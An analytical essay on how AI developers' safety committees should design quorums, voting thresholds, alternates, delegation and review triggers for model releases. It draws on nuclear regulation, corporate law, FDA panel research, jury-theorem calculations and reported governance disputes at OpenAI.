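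The outsider is the seven-member AI committee's nearest equivalent of the nonscientist. If the quorum is four members, including the outsider, the three team heads can still meet with the outsider and approve the release by 3–1. The rule ensures that the outsider sees the evidence and can object, but it gives the objection no extra weight in the vote.

The rule does let the outsider block a meeting by not attending, and even a well-meaning outsider will sometimes be ill. On the assumptions in the table, a quorum of any five members fails in 2.6% of meetings, but a quorum of five that must include one particular person fails in about 11%. If the company gave one of the other seats to a second outsider, and either could satisfy the rule, the rate would fall to about 3%, so a second outsider is worth recruiting.

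British nuclear regulation comes even closer to the seven-member example. *Licence Condition 13* (2024), an inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), covers the safety committee that each licensed site must have. The operator must appoint at least seven members, and at least five must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the operation. Even then, the team heads could still win by 3–2 against the outsider and one safety member. This matters less at a nuclear site because the committee only advises. ONR doesn't want it to "approve" anything, expects the minutes to record disagreements, and requires the operator to report any rejection of the committee's advice. An AI developer that used the same quorum for a committee with the power to decide would be copying only part of the safeguard.

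ONR also defines independence strictly. Members are not independent if they benefit from the operator in any way beyond their committee fees, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. A retired employee may serve as an independent member, but not as the only one. By this standard, the three safety and security staff on the AI committee aren't independent, even if they are willing to disagree with their colleagues. A professor who consults for the developer wouldn't be independent either.

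A charter should consider whether members have line responsibility, meaning direct responsibility for the work under review. Old specifications for the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe a review committee whose eleven members all held posts at the plant. The committee advised the station superintendent, who was also its chairman. Such a committee knows the plant well, but it is not independent.

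Nuclear operators have added reviewers who are more independent of the work they review. CENG, which ran several American plants, barred its independent assessors from having line responsibility for the area they assessed, and a review standard from the NRC (2015) applies a similar rule to auditors. Holtec describes a Nuclear Safety Review Board at the Palisades plant with members from inside and outside the operating organisation. The regulator has also been concerned with the make-up of the quorum. NRC's *Forwards revised Tech Spec pages, addressing constitution of quorum* (2018) lists changes that one plant made to its safety committee's rules at the NRC's request.

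An AI developer can apply the idea by capping the number of line managers who count towards the quorum. Suppose the quorum is five and at most two of the three team heads count towards it. If all three team heads and two opponents of a release attend, only four members count, so the meeting can't decide anything. If a third opponent attends, the meeting is valid, but the vote is 3–3 and the release fails. Every valid meeting includes at least three of the four other members, so the team heads can never outvote them alone.

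The cap protects against the team heads as well as a quorum of six does, and on the earlier assumptions it leaves about 6% of meetings without a quorum instead of 15%. However, two team heads and one safety member could still approve a release by 3–2 while two opponents were away, whereas a quorum of six would prevent any group of three from winning. The cap also lets two of the four non-line members stop the committee by staying away together.

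Some composition quorums require expertise rather than independence. Under a federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, two members of an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board make a quorum only if one of them is the member qualified to conduct the proceedings. A safety committee might require someone who can judge biological risk to be present when it decides on a model that can provide dangerous biological information. Each requirement adds a person whose absence can stop the meeting, so a charter should impose it only for decisions that need that expertise.

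### Members who stay away on purpose

If five of seven members must attend, any three can prevent a meeting by staying away. When the committee must approve a release, the three team heads gain nothing by doing this because they would block their own launch. But when the committee has only a veto, their absence would prevent the other four members from using it, even if all four opposed the release.

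Delaware's courts have shown little sympathy for absent directors. Laster quotes an older ruling that directors who had notice of a meeting and didn't attend had waived their right to be heard. If a quorum met without them, they can't later complain that nobody listened. But their waiver doesn't make a meeting valid if it lacked a quorum.

The usual remedy when a meeting lacks a quorum is to hold a second meeting with a lower one. The charter might require the chair to call the second meeting on three days' notice, the period the German Ethics Council uses for extraordinary meetings, with a quorum of four. The agenda should stay the same, and so should any requirement for an outsider or limit on line managers. Otherwise a group could deliberately make the first meeting fail to get a weaker quorum. Even with those conditions, members willing to wait for the second meeting can decide with fewer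 people.

A stricter charter could count members as present if they received proper notice and had no good reason to be away. That would end most tactical absences, but someone would have to judge excuses, and the "quorum" could include people who never heard the evidence. For a veto, it would be simpler to let three members lodge an objection that puts the model on hold until the full committee meets.

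### Who chooses the substitutes

Alternates, who stand in for absent members, make it easier to reach a quorum, but they also let whoever appoints them temporarily change the committee's balance. At Peach Bottom, the superintendent appointed the alternates to the committee that advised him, though no more than two could take part at once. At CENG, the plant's general manager appointed the committee's members and its chair, and the chair appointed the alternates, who had to have the same expertise as the members they replaced.

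Delaware law lets a board name alternate committee members in advance. The bylaws may also let the members at a meeting unanimously choose another director to replace someone absent or disqualified, even if too few members are present for a quorum. If only one member of a three-person committee attends, that member could then appoint a friendly director as a substitute, reach the default quorum of two, and decide with two votes.

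It is unclear whether alternates count toward the total membership used to calculate a quorum. National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* raises this question for Delaware committees. For a committee with seven regular members and two alternates, a majority is four if only the regular members are "then serving" and five if the alternates are too. A sentence in the charter saying whether alternates count would settle this.

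Under ONR's approach, an internal member of a nuclear safety committee may send a qualified deputy with the chair's prior agreement, but the deputy should not count towards the quorum. ONR's inspectors also look at how often deputies attend. Not counting deputies removes most of the benefit of choosing a compliant substitute, although more meetings will fall short of a quorum. A developer that can't accept this could let alternates count if the body that appoints the regular members also chooses the alternates in advance, and each alternate replaces only a member of the same kind. An executive seeking approval for a model should have no say in who replaces an absent safety member.

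### Losing the quorum during a meeting

A committee can start a meeting with a quorum and lose it before voting. The UAMS Institutional Review Board's *Quorum* (2002), a policy of the research ethics board at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, covers the loss of a quorum during a meeting and forbids official action unless a majority of members is present. Delaware's wording, which refers to a vote at a meeting "at which a quorum is present", most naturally requires a quorum at the time of the vote, but a safety committee's charter should make this explicit.

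The secretary should check the quorum again before each vote and whenever someone leaves or steps aside because of a conflict of interest. The check has to confirm both that enough members are present and that they include every required kind of member. If a research ethics board's only nonscientist leaves, the board loses its quorum even if everyone else stays. The AI committee would likewise lose its quorum if a required outsider left.

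Decisions the committee made before the departure should stand, and the remaining members can keep discussing the model without voting. This rule lets members who expect to lose a vote block it by walking out just beforehand. To limit the damage, the charter can let the committee reconvene the next day, by video if necessary, under the same conditions as any other second meeting.

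## Choosing the voting threshold and the default outcome

Besides a quorum, the charter must specify how many votes carry a decision and what happens to the model if neither side gets them. The default outcome should be chosen first, because requiring five votes out of seven can be strict or lax depending on what the five votes are for.

Under an approval rule, the committee must vote to release a model, and under a veto rule, it must vote to stop one. A developer could describe either rule as "a five-vote supermajority on safety decisions". On a seven-member committee with that threshold, three opponents can block a release under the approval rule, but under the veto rule three supporters can get the model released over four objections.

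When the threshold is four and all seven members vote for or against, the two rules give the same result. (In general, if a release needs k approvals from n members, n − k + 1 objections block it.) A missing vote favors the default outcome.

A charter sets a default, even if it doesn't use that word, when it treats a model as approved after ten days without a decision. Anyone who can delay the vote that long can then turn an approval rule into a veto rule, because the model is approved unless the committee blocks it before the deadline. A veto also does little good if members can't call a meeting in time to use it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that can hold ad hoc meetings only at the company's request can't respond adequately to emergencies.

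The right default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A developer that wrongly holds back a new high-risk model can release it next month, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a wrongful release, so it makes sense to require the committee's approval before release. A safety patch should go ahead unless the committee objects, since holding it back leaves the more dangerous version in use. If the committee makes no decision about a model already on the market, people keep using it. As a precaution, the charter could make approval of the riskiest models lapse after, say, six months unless the committee renews it.

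### The jury theorem, worked for seven members

The usual way to compare thresholds goes back to the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, this chance is above one half, and each is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (comparing groups with odd numbers of members), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

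The theorem also assumes that members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts, so it doesn't cover a team head who votes for release to collect a launch bonus.

If each of n members approves a release with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve is

P(at least k approvals) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

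Suppose each of the seven members wrongly approves an unsafe model with probability 0.3 and wrongly rejects a safe one with probability 0.2. All inputs to this section's calculations are illustrative, and a real committee could be much better or worse. A single such reviewer would release 30% of unsafe models. Under majority voting, a committee of three would release 21.6%, a committee of seven 12.6%, and a committee of fifteen 5.0%.

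The table applies the same two error rates to several ways of approving a release, with everyone present.

| Who must approve the release | Unsafe model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The chair alone | 30% | 20% |
| Both of two officers | 9% | 36% |
| Four of seven members | 12.6% | 3.3% |
| Four of seven, including two members who each hold a veto | 4.2% | 36.4% |
| Five of seven members | 2.9% | 14.8% |
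| Six of seven members | 0.4% | 42.3% |
| All seven members | 0.02% | 79.0% |

Requiring five votes instead of four cuts unsafe releases by more than three quarters but makes the committee block more than four times as many safe models.

The default outcome matters a lot when members are absent. Suppose two of the seven members are away and the charter still requires four votes. The remaining five release the unsafe model 3.1% of the time if four must approve a release, and 47.2% of the time if four must object to stop it. With all seven present, the figure is 12.6% under either rule. But requiring four approvals also makes the five members block a safe model 26.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% when four must object.

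An executive who can schedule the vote for a holiday week therefore gains a lot under a veto rule. Letting a majority of those present block the model would help. With five members present, three objections would then be enough, and the unsafe model would get through 16.3% of the time.

Drafters should also be careful with percentages, because rounding two thirds up to 67% can raise the number of votes required. Schuett and colleagues mention 67% as an example of a qualified majority. With seven voters, both thresholds require five votes. With six voters, two thirds requires four votes, but 67% requires five because 67% of six is 4.02. With three voters, two thirds requires two votes, while 67% requires all three.

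### Chairs, paired officers and unanimity

On a literal reading, OpenAI's advisory group lets its chair decide. This is fast, but it loses the advantage that Condorcet described, because the other six members can affect the result only by changing the chair's mind.

Joint approval by two officers, which is Anthropic's arrangement, releases fewer unsafe models than a simple majority of seven, but a five-of-seven rule does better than the two officers on both kinds of error. The comparison somewhat understates the officers' performance if they know far more about the model than an average committee member, which they may. It also somewhat overstates their performance by treating their judgements as independent, when two senior colleagues who talk every day will often agree for the same reasons.

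Giving two particular members a veto also looks worse than requiring any five votes. The calculation assumes the veto-holders are no better than their colleagues at spotting danger. If they are much better, or if they tend to make different mistakes, the veto can be worth having.

Members may vote differently under unanimity, so it may not be the safest rule even though it appears so in the table. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who consider when their own vote would matter. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only if everyone else has approved. A doubtful member of the safety committee could reason that six colleagues are unlikely to all be wrong, and approve despite the doubt. With the illustrative error rates and even odds to begin with, six independent approvals would outweigh the member's own doubt by about 100 to 1. But if several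 members reason this way, the six approvals no longer show what those six people believed. In the paper's model, unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

Scholars disagree about how far this applies to a real committee. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies with an analysis that includes mistrials and communication between jurors. A safety committee has rough equivalents of both, because its members talk before they vote and can meet again after a failed vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people may simply care about voting sincerely. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), however, quotes Feddersen's view that unanimity doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought. The better argument against unanimity is probably that it would block nearly four in five safe models.

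### When members make the same mistake

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Seven people who read the same evaluation report will tend to be right or wrong together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but votes still depend on common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, or even noise and heat in the room. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who held the same theoretical assumptions and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

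A crude extension of the voting model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half the time all seven members share one judgement, which is wrong as often as a single member's would be, and the other half they judge independently. Under a six-of-seven rule, the chance of releasing the unsafe model is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0038, or about 15%, compared with 0.4% if they always judged independently.

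| Approvals needed | Unsafe released, all judgements independent | Unsafe released, half shared | Safe blocked, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 12.6% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Five of seven | 2.9% | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| Six of seven | 0.4% | 15.2% | 31.2% |
| Seven of seven | 0.02% | 15.0% | 49.5% |

No threshold reduces the chance of releasing an unsafe model below 15%, because when the members share a mistaken approval, they all vote for it. Making the members more independent works much better than changing the threshold. If they shared a judgement only a fifth of the time, a five-of-seven rule would release an unsafe model 8.3% of the time and block a safe one 15.8% of the time. Both rates are lower than under unanimity in the more like-minded group.

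The case for giving an outsider a veto is also stronger when insiders share judgements. Suppose six insiders share a judgement half the time, while the outsider always judges independently. Under a six-of-seven rule, the committee still releases an unsafe model 15.2% of the time, because the six insiders can approve it without the outsider. If release instead requires four votes, including the outsider's, that falls to 8.3%, and the committee blocks slightly fewer safe models (28.7% instead of 31.2%). But an outsider who relies entirely on the insiders' report will share most of their mistakes, so the veto will add little.

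When committee members share errors, a unanimous vote can be less reassuring than a divided one. Suppose half the models that reach the committee are unsafe, and members share a judgement half the time. After a 7–0 vote for release, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 23%. After a 6–1 vote it is about 1%, because the lone objection shows that the members weren't all repeating one judgement. Real shared errors are messier than this, so the 1% shouldn't be treated as a forecast. *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper on courts whose judges may be captured, argues that the best rule can acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict, and cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an institution that had such a rule.

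Majority voting does worse still if the shared evidence is misleading. A model might fail a test of dangerous capabilities because the testers set the test up badly, and a careful reader of the results would then conclude that the model is safe. If each member wrongly approves with probability 0.7, a majority of seven approves 87.4% of the time. A larger committee would err even more often, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when members are more likely to be wrong than right.

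A developer that wants more reliable decisions should therefore put at least as much effort into getting independent evidence as into choosing the threshold. It could give an outside evaluator separate access to the model, ask a second internal team to test it without seeing the first team's results, and choose members who report to different executives. Members could also write down a provisional view before they meet. Discussion is usually still worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it makes members' votes less independent, because they share more information, but also tends to make each member better informed.

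### Voting one at a time or all at once

The best evidence on how voting procedure affects expert committees comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When an application to sell a drug or medical device is especially difficult, the agency may ask a committee of outside experts for a recommendation. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, explaining their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

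In August 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting to stop later voters from following earlier ones. Members now press electronic buttons, wait for the count, and then state how they voted and why.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old procedure and 29% under the new one. They fitted a model to separate herding from genuine agreement, and estimated that around half the members took earlier votes into account. About 9% of sequential votes were "herd votes", in which a member would have voted the other way without seeing colleagues' votes. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% against 38%), so outsiders whom an AI developer occasionally invites to vote may be too. They also estimated a 20% chance that a member's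 private information pointed the wrong way, which suggests that the illustrative error rates above are not unreasonable, although the panels were assessing drugs rather than AI models.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyzes both discussions and votes, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 that covered 1,091 voting questions. After the change, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings and questions. The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion by mapping its words by meaning and calculating how spread out they were. Discussions became broader, which accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Members also directed more of their questions at one another and shared the speaking time more equally. The researchers suggest that members who can't wait to see how their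 colleagues vote have to find out their colleagues' views beforehand.

Approved drugs also seem to have turned out better under simultaneous voting. Of the 70 drugs that committees recommended under sequential voting and the FDA approved, manufacturers or the agency later withdrew 6 (8.6%) for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under simultaneous voting. The committees hadn't simply become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning label, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%.

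These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Every committee changed its procedure on the same day, so there was no control group, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Drugs approved later also had less time to receive new warnings or be withdrawn. When the researchers adjusted for that, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not, which is unsurprising with only eleven cases.

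Procedure can still affect votes when members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of one FDA device panel's divided votes from 1997 to 2005, found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Later voters were also more often in the minority under sequential voting, which simple herding would not predict. Perhaps early speakers shape the majority view and late speakers react against it.

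For an AI safety committee, the change is easy enough to be worth making on this evidence. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* sums up the approach as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". Members should discuss the evidence fully, vote at the same time, and give their reasons after the count. It would also be sensible to vary the speaking order and ask the chair to speak last.

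### Abstentions, secret ballots and dissents

If the threshold is a share of all seats, abstentions and absences help the default outcome equally. Counting only votes cast removes that effect but lets fewer members decide.

Schuett and colleagues note that members may abstain because they feel poorly informed, are uncertain, or mildly disapprove but don't want to oppose the decision actively. In a vote on a high-risk release, someone who mildly disapproves should vote no. A member who lacks information should be able to request it and have the vote postponed once, for a fixed number of days. Meta's Oversight Board prohibits abstention when it deliberates on cases, and a safety committee could do the same for members without a conflict of interest. The rule would do little harm if members rarely wanted to abstain, and abstentions made up only 2.5% of votes at the FDA's committees. The drawback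 is that a forced vote may be little better than a guess.

Secret ballots are harder to judge. Secrecy gives employees some protection if they vote against a launch the chief executive wants. It also protects a member who votes for a release out of self-interest, and it prevents anyone from checking later whose judgement was good. On a committee of seven, colleagues could often guess how each member voted anyway.

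The FDA kept its advisory committee members' votes public when it made voting simultaneous. In explaining why, Urfalino and Costa (2010) discuss suspicions of collusion between experts and the drug industry in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*. An AI developer has a similar reason to record votes by name, since some committee members stand to gain from a release. A reasonable compromise is to keep the votes hidden until everyone has voted, then record them by name and give the record to the directors who oversee the committee. It would help if those directors, rather than the executive seeking the release, also decided whether a member keeps their seat.

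Anyone who votes against a release should have the right to attach a written dissent to the decision. The dissent should state which piece of evidence the member doubts and what result would change their mind, so that staff can test it. It should reach everyone with the power to override the committee, without the chair editing it first. Written dissents matter most when a committee only advises, because the people it advises may pay attention to the margin of the vote. The FDA follows its committees' recommendations 97.4% of the time when the vote is unanimous and 81.8% when there is only a majority. Pressure to appear unanimous would remove a signal that decision-makers appear to use.

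### How strict the threshold should be

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out when a committee should require more than a simple majority. In their model, n people independently judge a project and the organisation accepts it if at least k approve. (They call the rejection of a good project a "Type I error", whereas the research on FDA discussions uses the same term for the approval of a bad drug.) The best k depends on how often members make each kind of mistake, and on the ratio

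β = (share of bad projects × loss from a bad one) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from a good one).

If β equals 1 and members are equally prone to both mistakes, a simple majority is best. If β is above 1 and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, the committee should require more than a majority. The threshold should always be higher when the set of projects is worse. It should also be higher for a larger committee, but it should rise by less than the number of members added.

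Suppose that 5% of the models the seven-member committee sees are unsafe and that its members judge independently. The best threshold then depends on the ratio of the harm an unsafe release does to the good a safe release does. The committee should require four votes to approve a release if that ratio is below about 22, five if it is between about 22 and 209, six if it is between about 209 and 1,950, and all seven above that. The switch from five votes to six comes at about 209 because it blocks about 209 additional safe models for every additional unsafe one.

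Given the scale of the disasters that OpenAI's framework covers, it is easy to imagine an unsafe release doing hundreds or thousands of times as much harm as a safe release does good. Ratios that high seem to be a strong reason for very strict thresholds, but only if the members judge independently. If they share a judgement half the time, the rule that best separates safe models from unsafe ones is five of seven, which releases 82.6% of safe models and 16.4% of unsafe ones. In that case, once the ratio exceeds about 95, the developer would do better to release nothing until it has better evidence, whatever the threshold.

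Blocking a safe model usually only delays its release, so the developer typically loses a few weeks of revenue instead of the whole value of the release. This favours a stricter threshold. However, Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organisation can also lose its place in a race through delay, and AI developers believe they are in one. Executives also have as good an excuse to bypass a committee that blocks two in five safe models as one that often lacks a quorum.

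The number of stages matters as well as the number of votes. Sah and Stiglitz compare committees to hierarchies, where a project must pass every reviewer in turn, and to polyarchies, where any one reviewer can approve it. Suppose a majority of the seven members and the chief executive must both approve a release, and the chief executive makes independent mistakes at the same rates as a member. The company then releases 3.8% of unsafe models and blocks 22.7% of safe ones. If approval from either is enough, it releases 38.8% of unsafe models, more than if the chief executive decided alone.

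In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions under which polyarchies do better were the more plausible ones. That may be right for ordinary investments, where a missed opportunity can cost as much as a failure, but it is a poor guide to releases that could kill thousands of people.

Reviewing in sequence saves work because it stops at the first rejection. If all seven members had to approve one after another, an unsafe model would need 1.4 reviews on average and a safe one 4.0, instead of seven each. But models that pass take longer to review, and each reviewer knows that the previous ones approved, which brings back the herding problem.

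Repeated votes can also weaken a strict threshold. Under a five-of-seven rule, an unsafe model has a 2.9% chance of approval in one vote, but an 8.4% chance of approval in at least one of three votes if members judge it independently each time. The same people will mostly vote the same way again, so the true increase is probably smaller, unless the company changes the membership between votes. A charter can allow a new vote only when there is new evidence or a change to the model or its safeguards, and require that members receive the earlier dissents to read before they vote again.

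## Decisions taken without the full committee

Quorum rules and voting thresholds have no effect if the question never comes to a vote. A company can avoid a vote in four ways: staff can class the matter as outside the committee's scope, the committee can delegate its power, someone can invoke an urgent procedure, or an executive can override the result. Most developers need some version of all four, because a seven-member committee can't meet about every software fix. But an executive who expects to lose a vote will try the same four routes, so the wording of the rules that allow them matters as much as the voting threshold.

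### Which matters reach the committee

A scope trigger is an event that requires the company to bring a matter to the committee. The usual triggers are a new model, a capability threshold, internal use and expanded access.

A new model is the easiest trigger to recognise, but a product team can also avoid it most easily, by calling the model an update. OpenAI partly prevents this by also covering incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from larger ones) if their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly.

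A capability threshold is a better guide to danger than a model's name, but nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone tests the model. Developers can address this by starting the review earlier. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 commits the company to monitoring its most capable models for leading indicators of high-risk capabilities, and to assessing a model more deeply if it finds any. OpenAI applies its framework to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks.

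Internal use needs its own review trigger because a dangerous model can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI covers agents that only its own staff use if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Expanding access to an old model triggers another review. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights and adding significant features. A charter should also mention larger or different groups of users, because a model that is safe with 500 vetted testers may not be safe with the public.

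Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has been met. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when coverage is ambiguous, but it can do so only if someone raises the question. A product manager who feels sure that last year's Safeguards Report covers a new feature has no reason to raise it.

Suppose the three team heads on the seven-member committee regard a new model as a minor update, and the other four members disagree. If the chair decides what is in scope and is one of the team heads, the model is not reviewed. If a majority decides, the four can require a review, but only if they all know about the model and attend. If any single member can bring a matter into scope, only one of the four needs to notice the model for it to be reviewed.

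The last rule is the best one. It works only if staff log every planned deployment, including those they consider out of scope, and members see the log before anything goes live. A disputed model should stay in scope until the committee votes to remove it. The rule will cause some pointless reviews, and a member who dislikes a launch can use it to force a review, but that member still has to win the vote.

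### The Deployment Safety Board

Two reported episodes at OpenAI concerned whether a model needed review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, and that certain capability thresholds trigger a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment. It said they had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

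In late 2022, Microsoft tested a Bing chatbot in India that was reportedly built on an early version of GPT-4. Futurism reported in 2023 that some testers were complaining about the chatbot's behaviour by late November, more than two months before the Western launch. Semafor pointed out that year that Microsoft hadn't disclosed the test, though a spokesperson later seemed to confirm it to Futurism.

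Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about what was probably the same test. According to Courthouse News, she said OpenAI had launched test versions of ChatGPT in India through its partnership with Microsoft without initial safety or board approval. She took this as a sign that OpenAI wasn't upholding its safety processes. She thought people needed to know that the company followed those processes reliably, whether or not this test was dangerous.

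Microsoft's account and Campbell's can both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test but before the wider launch. The companies may also have disagreed about whether a limited test counted as a "first release", or never settled the question. A charter can prevent that dispute by defining release as any use by people outside the company, however few they are and wherever they live. When two companies share a committee, the charter should also name one person at each company who must notify the committee, or each company may assume the other has done so.

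The other episode comes from a deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati reportedly testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

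According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness named Schizer said a company's board could not accept such conduct, but Molo had asked him to assume the alleged facts were true.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit founding, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. The public evidence on that is mainly her sworn account and an opposing lawyer's claims.

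If her account is right, someone with an interest in the launch claimed orally that there was an exemption. A charter could require the person granting an exemption to sign it, give a reason and send it directly to every committee member before it takes effect. A lawyer's opinion that the law doesn't require a review shouldn't be enough, because the charter may still require one.

### Delegating the committee's power

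Delegation is harder to object to than a skipped review because the committee agrees to it. Trouble usually comes later, when the people holding the power change or use it for something their colleagues didn't expect. A grant of power should settle six things:

- **Subject:** The grant should name the decisions it covers, such as updates to a model the committee has already approved. "Urgent matters" is too vague, since the holder would decide what was urgent.
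- **Holder:** It should name the people or posts that hold the power. If a group holds it, the grant should fix the group's size and the kinds of member it must include.
- **Limits:** Some decisions should stay with the full committee, including the first release of a high-risk model and any release of weights.
- **Expiry:** The power should end on a fixed date, perhaps after 90 days, and earlier if a member leaves the group.
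- **Reporting:** The holder should tell every committee member about each decision, before it takes effect if possible.
- **No further delegation:** The holder must not pass the power to anyone else.

A committee of directors needs these terms because Delaware law lets it create a subcommittee of one member and give that subcommittee all of its powers, unless the company's documents forbid this.

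The U.S. Supreme Court case *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010) shows what can go wrong. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. Its statute also lets it delegate its powers to a group of "three or more members", and such a group has a quorum of two.

In December 2007 the Board had four members and expected to lose two of them at the end of the month. That would leave it one short of a quorum, so the four members delegated all of the Board's powers to a group of three of them, Liebman, Schaumber and Kirsanow. The delegation took effect on December 28. Kirsanow's appointment expired three days later, and Liebman and Schaumber carried on as a two-member quorum of the three-member group.

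In 2003 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the National Labor Relations Board that a three-member group holding the board's delegated powers could keep deciding cases as long as two members remained. Relying on this advice, the two remaining members decided almost 600 cases over 27 months. They upheld two unfair labour practice complaints against New Process Steel, which argued in court that two members had no power to decide cases.

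The Supreme Court agreed with the company by five votes to four. It reasoned mainly that the statute made sense as a whole only if the group kept three members while it held the power. On the government's reading, the Board could have added a third member one minute before that member's term ended, and two people could then have run the Board indefinitely. That would have made the Board's quorum of three almost meaningless. The majority added that Congress could easily have authorised a two-member Board in plain words. It also noted that the Board had long formed a new group when a member's term expired.

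Two members could still decide a particular case if the third had to step aside. The majority explained that a quorum determines how many members must take part in a decision, but doesn't establish that the group is properly constituted. The majority also declined to cast doubt on the Board's delegations to nonmembers, such as its general counsel, because those raised a separate question.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought the text plainly allowed what the Board had done. A quorum rule doesn't normally depend on why someone is absent, and the statute provided that a vacancy would not impair the remaining members' right to act. He conceded that Congress probably hadn't expected two members to run the Board for so long, but he thought it even clearer that Congress hadn't wanted the Board to shut down.

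Kennedy's argument about shutdowns is weaker for model releases. Workers and employers go without a ruling when a labour board can't act, whereas a release is only delayed if a safety subgroup can't approve it. His argument is much stronger for a subgroup that can withdraw a dangerous model. That subgroup should keep its power to do so even if it loses a member.

The decision interprets one federal statute and doesn't bind an AI developer. Delaware's defaults would lead to the opposite result, because the quorum of a subcommittee of directors is a majority of those *then serving*. Suppose the seven-member committee's charter copied that default, and the committee delegated its power to two team heads and one safety member. If the safety member left the company, the two team heads could approve a release by 2–0. The charter can prevent this by letting the group approve releases only while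 all three seats are filled. It could still let two members decide when the third is ill or has a conflict of interest, provided they aren't both team heads.

The Board's delegation was set to expire automatically when the Board returned to at least three members, which did not happen until March 2010. A safety committee should use a fixed expiry date instead, because whoever benefits from a delegation may be in no hurry to fill an empty seat.

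### Letting any member call a matter back

American animal research committees delegate much of their work but keep most of their control through a procedure called designated-member review. Under federal regulations, every member receives a list of proposed projects before the review and can read the full descriptions. Any member can then require the full committee to consider a project. If nobody does, the chair assigns at least one qualified member to review it. These reviewers can approve the project, require changes or send it to the full committee, but they can't reject it on their own.

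If an AI safety committee adopted this rule, a chair who favoured a release could still pick a friendly reviewer, but any of the four opponents could take the decision away from that reviewer. The group in *New Process Steel* was not subject to this kind of check.

The safeguard works only if members read the list. Suppose, as in the earlier voting calculations, that each of the seven members independently approves an unsafe model 30% of the time, and that a model sent to the full committee needs four votes. If the six other members examine every model and call back those they think unsafe, 12.6% of unsafe models get through, the same as under a full vote. If each examines only half the models, about 14% get through, rising to about 26% if each examines one in ten and 35% if nobody examines any. The 35% is higher than the 30% for a single reviewer because the full committee approves some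 of the unsafe models that the reviewer doubted and sent to it.

Designated review therefore suits a moderate number of routine decisions, such as updates to approved models. If the committee receives forty notices a week, members will stop reading them. Each notice should state what has changed, and members should have a few working days to respond. They shouldn't have to give reasons for calling a matter back, since an employee who has to justify a suspicion to a product head may stay silent.

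### Urgent decisions

Committees commonly handle urgent matters by written consent or by letting the chair act. The two procedures have opposite weaknesses.

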